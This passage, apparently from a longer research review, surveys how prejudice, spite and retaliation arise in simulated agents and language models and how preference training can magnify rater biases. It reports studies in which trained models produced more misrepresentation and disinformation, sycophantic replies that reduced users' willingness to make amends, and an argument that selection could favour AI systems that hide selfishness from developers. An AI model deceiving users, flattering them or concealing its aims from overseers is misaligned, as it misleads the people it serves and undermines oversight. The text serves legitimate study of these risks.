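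After every 5,000 games, each agent had a 10% chance of copying another agent's strategy, and was most likely to copy a high-scoring agent. Strategies then underwent small random mutations. All the agents began without prejudice, but within 10,000 generations prejudice had become established, and agents mainly dealt with and copied members of their own group. Cooperation also rose, mostly inside groups. Prejudiced agents kept what they would otherwise have given to outsiders who might never help them in return. As prejudiced agents became more common, unprejudiced agents kept helping outsiders but got less and less help back.

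Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents dealt with their own group and how often they copied it. Three quite different settings produced about the same amount of cooperation, with very different amounts of prejudice:

| Dealings within own group | Copying within own group | Average prejudice (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

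Since every agent started at zero, the first mutations could only increase prejudice. If mutation picks evenly among the possible levels, it would push the average towards 0.5 even without selection. The clearest sign of selection is therefore in the top row, where prejudice stayed near zero although mutation kept reintroducing it. A bad reputation among outsiders harmed agents that depended on them for help.

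Prejudice was hard to reverse. In a population that began fully prejudiced, it declined only when about 90% of interactions were with outsiders, and in that case it declined further as the number of sub-populations grew. Prejudice also spread more easily when one sub-population was much smaller than the other, because a successful strategy can spread through a small group quickly.

Even the most prejudiced of these agents only withheld help. None of them could accept a loss in order to harm another agent, so the simulation shows how discrimination can evolve but provides no evidence about spite.

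Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game harms the other side at the refuser's own expense. In Patra and colleagues' model, every agent offered either 10% or 50% of the money and demanded at least 10% or 50% when it received an offer. A spiteful agent offered 10% and demanded 50%. Some agents were also prejudiced in favor of one another. When they played each other, they raised a low offer by an amount e and lowered a high demand by e.

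Two prejudiced, spiteful agents therefore offer each other 0.1 + e and demand 0.5 − e. They can make a deal if

0.1 + e ≥ 0.5 − e, so e ≥ 0.2

Below that threshold, spiteful agents refuse each other and earn nothing, but above it all their deals with each other go through. The simulated populations changed abruptly at exactly this point, and spite became common. With 100 agents and strong selection, spiteful agents came to make up about half the population.

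Relative scoring cannot explain this, because it favours spite most in small populations, whereas here the jump was larger in bigger ones. When Patra and colleagues limited prejudice to hostility to outsiders, they found no sharp rise in spite, though they do not present those results in detail. This may be because spiteful agents in that version would still refuse each other. The researchers set the strength of prejudice themselves, so the model shows what strong favouritism can lead to but not how it would begin.

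### How matching changes the motives that evolve

Unlike the agents above, which followed fixed rules, the neural networks in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) learned their own behaviour, and their motives evolved. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two dilemmas on a small map. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so agents that picked too fast destroyed the supply.

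Reinforcement learning trained each agent on the apples it collected plus an internal reward shaped by evolution. A small network calculated the internal reward from how well each player was doing, so an agent could come to value its partners' success or failure in itself, much like the fishing-ground agents, which gave weight to the other's payoff.

Without any internal reward, the agents failed at both games. In Cleanup they collected almost nothing, and in Harvest they got only the 400 or so apples available to players who strip the map as quickly as possible. Whether evolution improved on this depended on who played with whom and on whose score counted:

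| Partners | Score that decided which internal rewards survived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The agent's own | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | The agent's own | Very high scores in both games |
| Random, but all five use the same internal reward | The group's total | About as good as matching similar agents |

Matching similar agents did not increase cooperation unless they also had an internal reward that could evolve. With random partners, a cooperative motive mostly benefits others, so selection does little to preserve it. When cooperators play together, they receive the benefits themselves. Sharing one internal reward has a similar effect, because no player in the group can gain by having a more selfish reward than its partners.

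The agents could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50, which the designers allowed so that agents could punish free riders. In Harvest, agents fined one another more often when each had its own internal reward than when all five shared one based on past rewards. Sharing alone doesn't explain the difference, since agents that shared an internal reward based on expected future rewards also fined one another more.

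Relative scoring gave the agents little reason to impose these fines, even though the fines look spiteful. Taking 50 points from one of 49 rivals lowers the rivals' average by about 1.02 points, barely more than the agent loses by imposing the fine. The agents may have been punishing greedy pickers, or they may have learned badly. To find out which, the researchers would have had to vary whether a fine could still change anyone's behaviour.

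### Group biases that need no competition

An agent can also learn from its own rewards to discriminate, without competing for survival. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) had six players pair up to row boats across a river to reach apples. Rowing hard was worthwhile only if the partner did the same, so the game was a Stag Hunt. Each player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it for one session.

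A single learner trained among 20 partners whose behaviour no longer changed. Half the partners were purple and half were teal. Half of the 20 also cooperated, and the researchers varied how strongly colour was linked to cooperation. In the most biased communities, every partner of one colour cooperated and every partner of the other defected. The researchers then tested the learner among new partners whose colour did not predict whether they would cooperate.

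Learners from highly biased communities still chose by colour. On the researchers' index, an agent that picks partners at random scores between about −10 and 10, and one that cares only about colour scores between 28 and 48. Memory and longer sessions reduced the average:

| | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No memory, 8 races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
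| Memory, 8 races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory discriminated less by the end of a session than at the start. Even these agents never reliably chose partners based on the partners' past behavior, though they could watch everyone row.

Choosing partners by colour can lower an agent's score. Suppose two agents score 3 points each when both cooperate, an agent that cooperates alone scores nothing, and half of the available partners cooperate. Over eight races, an agent that keeps choosing by colour and always cooperates scores 12 points on average. An agent that watches the other boats during the first race, and then rows only with known cooperators, averages 22.5. The trained agents behaved more like the first one.

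The learners had picked up a rule of thumb that increased their reward in training, and they kept using it where it did not. Their behaviour was not aimed at making either colour do badly. Training strengthened the rule because it increased reward, so this is a selected bias, even though no agent ever displaced another. The learned bias also grew roughly in line with the bias in the training community. The researchers had expected a sudden switch, because a reward-maximising agent should fully exploit any detectable link between colour and behaviour.

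In-group favouritism is harder to produce through competition than it may seem. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) describes it as a puzzle because it is not easily evolutionarily stable. In the paper's model, agents share reputation information only within their groups.

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, produced it with no selection at all. They placed 1,000 agents in a network, gave each ten neighbours, and divided them at random into two meaningless groups. Neighbours played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the partner 3. From experience, each agent estimated p, the chance that a partner would cooperate if it cooperated itself, and q, the chance that the partner would cooperate if it defected. It cooperated when

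3p − 1 > 3q

Both estimates, p and q, start at one half, so every agent begins by defecting. After an agent and its partner have both defected for n rounds in a row, q falls to 1 / (n + 2). The agent first tries cooperation after five such rounds, when q is 1/7. If the partner has reached the same point, cooperation brings a reward and p rises. Agents that kept a separate record for each neighbour ended up cooperating about 84% of the time, with no difference between groups.

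Montrey and Shultz then changed only how agents tracked the other group. Agents still told members of their own group apart, but they kept a single record for all outsiders. If one outsider defected, that counted against all of them, and the agent began defecting against outsiders who had done nothing to it. Those outsiders then held this against the agent's whole group. Cooperation between the groups collapsed, while cooperation within them survived.

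The modellers built in this inability to tell outsiders apart, based on research on people. But new agents inherited nothing from the agents they replaced, so each agent's hostility came from its own experience. Dividing the population into more groups reduced the problem, since each mistake then affected fewer neighbours. An AI purchasing agent could become hostile in the same way if it filed its past dealings under the company that made its partner's model.

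### Populations of language models

Experiments with language models involve human data from the start. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gave 12 copies of one model 10 units of a resource each and matched them in pairs. In each pair, the donor could give away any amount, and the recipient received double. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner had given before that.

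After 12 rounds, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next generation. The experiment ran for ten generations. The models' weights never changed, so any evolution happened in the text of the prompts.

The three models, all now old, went in different directions:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** became more generous on average, though only three of its five runs took off. In those three, the first generation had given away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.
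- **GPT-4o** became less generous in all five runs. One first-generation strategy opened with a gift of 20%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 6%.
- **Gemini 1.5 Flash** varied from run to run, and several promising runs ended in a sudden collapse of cooperation.

All three models faced the same rule for survival, so the rule alone can't explain these differences. They may have arisen because new agents did not vary randomly the way mutations do. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If that pattern is real, much of the change came from each model's existing disposition, which shifted every generation in the same direction. Vallinder and Hughes note that a proper test would compare the new agents' strategies against an unchanging population.

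In a further experiment, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%, and the Claude populations ended up richer than they did without the option.

Competition probably did not produce Gemini's readiness to punish. An agent gives up 1 unit to destroy 2 units held by one of its 11 rivals, which lowers the rivals' average by only 0.18. An agent that punished therefore fell behind its average rival, unless its punishments made others more generous. The models probably differed in their tendency to punish before the first generation began.

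In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did change the models' weights. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the readers said about both versions.

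After training in this second way, harmful content was more common in nine of ten comparisons:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
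| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, and the largest relative increase, in Qwen's social media posts, started from a very low rate. Falsehood also didn't always bring success. The rate of misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40%, but they beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.5% of the time.

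The populist messages come closest to a bias against cooperation. In one case, an untrained model's message called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions' messages described the candidate as opposing an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". This hostility is a way to win votes, and a model that has learned it may still bargain fairly. The contest could hardly have rewarded spite, because a message could win or lose but could not lower its rival's score. Human data influenced both the models and, through GPT-4o mini, the audience that judged them.

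### Whether AI development selects in the same way

In each of these experiments, the researchers fixed the rule that decided what survived. Outside the laboratory, companies, customers and governments decide which AI systems to keep. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems all the same, because it needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

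- **Variation:** there will be many AI systems, which differ from one another.
- **Retention:** new systems resemble earlier ones, since developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch.
- **Differential fitness:** people copy and use some systems more than others.

Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and will sometimes earn more, so its rivals face pressure to copy them. On this account, a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less careful ones will outcompete them. AI generations can also be so short that large changes could build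 up quickly.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reply that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard these systems as domesticated. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

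AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, with some understanding of what a change will do, whereas blind evolution mostly works through small changes that pass from parent to offspring. The more foresight guides AI development, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to have the traits that blind evolution produces.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

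Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that a selfish system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They argue that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that selection could build up the trait gradually only if developers failed to act against it for many generations. This is a good answer to stories about scheming systems, but it works less well against another of Hendrycks' examples, in which people reward a system for appearing useful or for telling them what they already believe. People can select for this behavior by mistake, even if the system has no selfish motive to begin with.

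Both sides are arguing about selfishness in Hendrycks' sense, which includes plain greed, rather than about spite in particular. Competition between companies would favour spite only under narrower conditions, for instance if customers compared agents by who came out ahead in their dealings with each other, which they might well do. A client who wants a tough negotiator is choosing much as the buyer of a fighting dog does, and the agent is still domesticated.

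Domestication protects better against unwanted traits that the breeder can see. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich cite, distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best. El and Zou's experiment resembles unconscious selection, because the training kept whatever the audience preferred and the falsehoods came with it. A breeder who notices that a dog bites can refuse to breed from it, but at the rate of misrepresentation that Qwen reached, a developer who checked 50 of its sales pitches at random would more likely than not find no misrepresentation.

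## How human feedback can pass a bias to a model

El and Zou trained their models on whichever message a simulated audience preferred. In preference training, people choose between the replies, so a bias that enters through their choices counts as inherited, even though the training selects among replies.

Suppose the seller's agent from the opening case is still in training, and the developer asks raters to compare two replies to the buyer's final offer of $20. In the retaliatory reply, the agent refuses and tells the buyer that a greedy offer deserves nothing. In the conciliatory reply, it accepts. Depending on how the developer trains the model, the agent can end up almost always giving the reply that only a slight majority of raters preferred.

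### From the raters' choices to the model's behaviour

To fit a reward model's scores, r, to the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 100%. Working backwards, if a share p of raters prefers A, the gap must be

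r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters prefer the retaliatory reply, it scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 more than the conciliatory one. The gap would be the same whether 60 of 100 raters loved the retaliatory reply and 40 hated it, or all 100 were nearly indifferent and each had a 60% chance of choosing it.

The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score well. A model that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise the average, over the model's replies y, of

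r(y) − b × ln(new(y) / start(y))

Here start(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of a reply before and after training, and b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best balance this quantity is the same for every reply, since otherwise the model could do better by moving some probability from a reply with a low value to one with a high value. Solving for new(y) gives the formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) state in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*:

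new(y) is proportional to start(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

With only two possible replies, the formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability of retaliating divided by the probability of not retaliating:

new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

Suppose the starting model retaliates 10% of the time, so its odds of retaliating are 1 to 9. With b = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The odds rise to about 6.4 to 1, and the model retaliates about 87% of the time. With b = 1, the odds grow only by half, and the rate rises to 14%. If 60% of raters prefer the conciliatory reply instead, training with b = 0.1 divides the odds by about 58 and cuts retaliation to about 0.2%.

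| Raters who prefer retaliation | Model retaliates, b = 0.1 | Model retaliates, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 48% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% | 11% |
| 55% | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 87% | 14% |

With a weak penalty, feedback magnifies the bias of a slight majority and nearly erases the bias of a minority. Xiao and colleagues named this "preference collapse". They concluded that preserving the full range of preferences would require a different penalty, one that rewards the model for varied replies. If training ignored the starting model and made each reply's probability proportional to exp(r(y)), the agent would retaliate 60% of the time, matching the raters' share.

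Training also magnifies chance differences between samples of raters. If 100 raters judge the pair and 60 prefer retaliation, the margin of error on that share is almost 10 percentage points. With b = 0.1, shares within that margin lead to retaliation rates from about 12% to more than 99%. A developer who recruited another 100 people from the same population could get a very different agent. Recruiting in another country could make a larger difference, given how much the punishment of generous players varied between the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied.

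The result also depends on how often the starting model retaliates. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same feedback with b = 0.1 raises the rate to 37%, and if it never retaliates, the formula leaves the rate at zero. Feedback of this kind strengthens or weakens habits the model already has, so a vengeful agent may have learned to retaliate from human text and then been influenced by its raters in how strongly it tends to do so.

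All these rates describe the ideal end point of training, but in practice developers stop earlier and the reward model makes mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses no separate reward model, has the same ideal end point.

### How imitation differs

Supervised fine-tuning does not magnify a bias in this way. It adjusts the model to make the example replies as probable as possible, which the model does best by matching how often each kind of reply appears in the examples. If 60% of the demonstrators refuse the $20, the trained model should refuse about 60% of the time.

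The two methods can therefore produce very different agents from the same group of people. Suppose one person in ten would refuse the $20, but six in ten would rather see an agent refuse it. An agent trained to imitate what these people do would refuse 10% of the time. Training it further on their judgements, with b = 0.1, would raise that to 87%.

A test can hide this difference through its temperature, a setting on most models that controls how strongly they favour their most likely words. When the answer depends on a single word, such as "accept" or "refuse", a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A model that has learned to refuse 60% of the time will refuse 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time at zero. An investigator comparing a model with its demonstrators should use a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

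### People who believe they are training an AI

Raters know they are shaping a machine, and this may change how they behave. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this idea in five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants accepted or refused splits proposed by other people or an AI. Some were told that their choices would train an AI proposer, and the others were told nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI gave up money to press for fair splits, whether or not they could gain from the AI's training later. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the Washington University in St. Louis press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

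Several of the variations tested selfish or accidental explanations. Participants who expect to face the same AI again might refuse a low offer to get better offers later, so in one version other people would face it instead. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, describes another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI after training. People still refused more unfair offers in both versions. A small webcam icon on the screen reminded participants of the training, and they might also have behaved better because it made them feel watched. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the effect remained when the researchers removed the icon.

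Participants returned two or three days after the first session and played again, knowing that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session refused unfair offers as before. Their first-session refusals could pass the calibration test for deterrence, because an AI proposer might learn from them to offer more. No AI was learning in the second session, so teaching one cannot explain the later refusals. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

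*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper, describes the method in more detail. Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, with offers from $1 to $6. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people believed they were training an AI that they would meet in a later session, and 103 did not. The first group accepted fewer unfair offers, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation based on the reported statistics. The groups did not differ on fair offers.

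A second experiment added people who believed that only others would meet the AI. They refused unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet it themselves. Both groups of trainers refused these offers more often than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation. This time the trainers were also stricter about fair offers. This difference seems to have come from $4 offers, which the control group accepted more readily. Whether an offer supposedly came from a person or an AI made no significant difference in either experiment.

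These refusals cost participants very little. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down $3 meant a 1-in-24 chance of losing 15 cents. Refusing every unfair offer would have cost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so a rater with real money at risk might be less strict. But a paid rater who compares two replies has nothing at risk, and in that respect is closer to the participants than to a real seller.

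The participants' motives are uncertain because the researchers did not ask about them. Kool suggested in the press release that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. Participants in the 2023 study were also not told how the AI would learn from them. Treiman and colleagues expect people would punish more if they knew the AI was maximising its own earnings.

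The effect on a model would depend on how a developer used the choices. An AI proposer trained to earn as much as possible from these participants would learn to offer more, and fewer of its deals would fail. An AI responder trained to imitate the participants would learn to refuse low offers, even when refusing could not teach its partner to offer more.

In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that their choices would train an AI responder, which would answer proposals that they or other participants made in a later session. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible across both sessions had a good reason to accept low offers, because they would receive the money at once and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants refused unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take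 this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, and so pass on their own biases. A participant may also have sincerely thought that an AI should stand up for fairness. Either way, an agent that copied these refusals and then worked for a seller would turn down the $20.

Not everyone who supplies training data behaves like this. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to read how their data would train an AI. Most agreed to the training without reading the information, and they then played much like people who knew nothing about the training. Only those who read it refused unfair offers more often. They may have cared more about fairness from the start, since they chose to read it. But the result suggests that feedback from professional raters, who know what their judgements are for, may differ from feedback from customers who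 clicked past a company's consent notice.

People can also use training to spread hostility on purpose. Treiman and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users set out to teach it racism, sexism and antisemitism, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### What people approve of and what they do

Feedback could also make a model kinder than the people who rate its replies, because they reward conduct they approve of, which may be much better than their own. Someone who sulked for a week after an insult may still give a low rating to a reply that recommends sulking.

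Shapira and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model and an "aligned" model from the same developer, which had gone through post-training. If post-training pulls a model towards approved conduct, the aligned model should be worse than the base model at predicting the behaviour of people who do not act that way.

The researchers gave both models the rules of a game and everything that had happened so far, up to the point where a person had to decide. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject", and measured how well these probabilities correlated with 10,050 real decisions. The people had played four kinds of game over several rounds:

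- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round.
- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller sends messages about a product's quality, and a buyer decides each time whether to buy.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller with private valuations exchange price proposals.
- **Repeated matrix games:** ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

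They also tested two kinds of decision with no history, single-round games with two players and choices between lotteries. The table counts the pairs in which each model made the better predictions, after the researchers had excluded pairs that gave unusable or uninformative results:

| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
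| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the longer games. Aligned models predicted better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 pairs to 32, and had smaller leads in the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion. From the second round on, base models predicted better, by 82 pairs to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Base models therefore did better once players had something to react to, such as a stingy offer or a broken promise.

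Base models still won by about five to one when both models received the same prompt, so the prompt's format does not explain the result. Asking the models to play a selfish or emotional role did not help much either. Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-training did not simply damage the models, since aligned models did better on the single-round games and the lotteries. They explain the result with the formula given earlier. Raters approve of cooperative and fair replies, so training concentrates probability on these and takes it away from bluffing and retaliation.

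That explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly. Correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices, not whether the model overestimates kindness on average. If people accept three offers 10%, 30% and 50% of the time and a model predicts 30%, 50% and 70%, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. A model with a lower correlation may predict forgiveness where people retaliate, or it may track earlier rounds poorly. The single-round games and the lotteries cannot rule out the second possibility, because they have no earlier rounds.

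"Normative" here also covers both what people approve of and what textbooks recommend, and post-training may have taught the models both. In the single-round games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium than the base models' were, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to defect, which few raters would call kind. The aligned models had usually gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so comparing them with the base models cannot show how much of the change came from raters. That would require comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training.

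Training a model on approved conduct may make it retaliate less, which reduces a bias, but may also leave it expecting too little retaliation from people. That false belief could make it lose deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose an agent expects a human seller to accept $20 out of $100 because accepting is sensible, and the seller angrily refuses. Both sides lose the deal, even though the agent was not trying to harm anyone.

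The behaviour people approve of is not always kinder than their own. Treiman's participants refused more unfair offers when they thought an AI would learn from their responses, so they held the AI to a stricter standard than they normally applied to themselves. People may want an agent to be gentle in a family quarrel but firm with a greedy buyer. An investigator therefore can't assume that feedback always pushes in one direction, and needs to look at the raters' judgements on the kind of dispute in question.

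### Raters who are on one side of a dispute

A user who asks for advice about their own quarrel may judge the reply less impartially than a rater who reads about a quarrel between strangers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people judge replies that take their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

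In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which a crowd of online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They imagined being the narrator and read a reply that either approved of the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the crowd. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Replies that took the user's side had these effects, compared with replies that did not:

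| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise or put things right. The replies may have had this effect because they mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings don't measure what share of people would choose the sycophantic one in a direct comparison. But training with a weak penalty could magnify even a small majority preference.

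A model that learned from such ratings would harm the people it advises, even if it were not spiteful or vengeful itself, because they would miss the chance to mend a friendship. As a negotiator, it might also adopt its client's self-serving view of a fair settlement. The plaintiffs and defendants in the experiments by Babcock and colleagues already disagreed widely, and two agents that each agreed with their own client would not narrow that disagreement.

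Existing preference data give this worry only partial support. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets that record which reply people preferred. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation or to suggest indirect action. These raters seem to have rewarded warmth, which need not make a dispute worse, because a reply can sympathise with somebody's anger and still advise them to apologise.

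Feedback may also be blamed for biases a model already had. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models, using three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Human preferences could still have influenced the models during supervised fine-tuning, because people or preference-trained models may have written the example replies. Vengefulness may also develop differently from sycophancy. Still, the result is a good reason not to blame the raters just because that explanation is plausible.

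One of these tests, *ELEPHANT*, could be adapted to look for one-sidedness in an agent. Yang and colleagues describe it as including 1,591 pairs of posts about the same conflict, the first from the side of a person whom readers had cleared of blame and the second from the other side. A model that clears the narrator both times sides with whoever is speaking. An investigator could give a negotiating agent the same contract dispute twice, once as the buyer's agent and once as the seller's, and compare the prices it calls fair.

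### What the reward model adds

Human feedback often reaches the trained model through a reward model, which can add its own biases. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of human text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that biases in its values carry over from that training. A preference for retaliation could therefore reach the final model even if no rater had it.

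An investigator can check for this by holding back some of the raters' judgements when training the reward model, then comparing them with its scores. Suppose that raters split evenly over whether an agent should refuse a stingy offer, but the reward model scores refusal 0.2 higher, the gap that a 55% majority for refusal would have produced. With b = 0.1, that gap raises the agent's refusal rate from 10% to 45%. The fault is then in the reward model, and recruiting different raters may not remove it.

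The same method can test for group bias, which researchers have hardly studied in reward models. The investigator writes a dispute between members of two groups, adds a retaliatory and a conciliatory reply, and swaps the names of the groups. A fair reward model should give the same gap between the two replies' scores both times. If the gap shifts by 0.2 in favor of retaliation when the wrongdoer belongs to one group, training with b = 0.1 multiplies the odds of retaliating against that group by about 7.

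A difference in scores doesn't show which feature of a reply led the raters or the reward model to score it higher. The refusal of the $20 may have scored higher because it sounded confident, or because it was longer and better written. To separate the decision from the tone, the investigator can write four replies of the same length: a polite refusal, a rude refusal, a polite acceptance and a curt acceptance. If both refusals beat both acceptances, the preference is for refusing. If the polite replies beat the other two, the raters were favouring politeness rather than retaliation, and removing their votes for the refusal would discard harmless judgements. Filtering votes can have a large effect. With 60 votes for retaliation and 40 against, discarding 25 of the 60 would lower the agent's rate of retaliation from 87% to about 3%.

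## Finding the stage of training at which a bias appears

Auditing the raters and the reward model makes sense only if the bias appeared during preference training. An investigator can check this first by testing copies of the model saved before and after each stage. But a bias may become visible at a later stage than the one that caused it, because later training can bring out a tendency the base model already had. So the investigator also needs to change the training data and see whether the bias changes with it.

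### The procedure

With full access to a model's training, the work has four steps:

1. Collect the base model and the checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after any later stage. Each must descend directly from the one before.
2. Run the same tests on every checkpoint, with the neutral control for each test.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, which change such things as the order of the training examples.
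4. Take a second base model with its own fine-tuning data, and fine-tune each base model on the other's data. This is cross-tuning, and it shows whether the bias follows the model or the data.

The controls are necessary because a stage of training can change how often a model refuses offers of any kind. To find out whether a stage made the model more vengeful, the investigator compares two differences:

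change in bias = (trigger rate − control rate) after the stage − (trigger rate − control rate) before it

Suppose a base model refuses an 80:20 split in 30% of games when the buyer chose it and in 28% when a lottery produced it. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates are 45% and 20%. The average refusal rate rises only from 29% to 32.5%, but the bias, measured as the gap between the two rates, grows by 23 percentage points, from 2 to 25.

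Every checkpoint also reflects all the earlier stages, so a single sequence of stages cannot isolate the effect of the latest one. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five sequences, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning. One stops there, one adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), one adds reinforcement learning, and two add both, in opposite orders. If a bias grows during DPO wherever DPO comes in the sequence, DPO is probably responsible. If it grows during DPO only when reinforcement learning came first, the effect depends on both stages.

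### Cooperation at three stages of training

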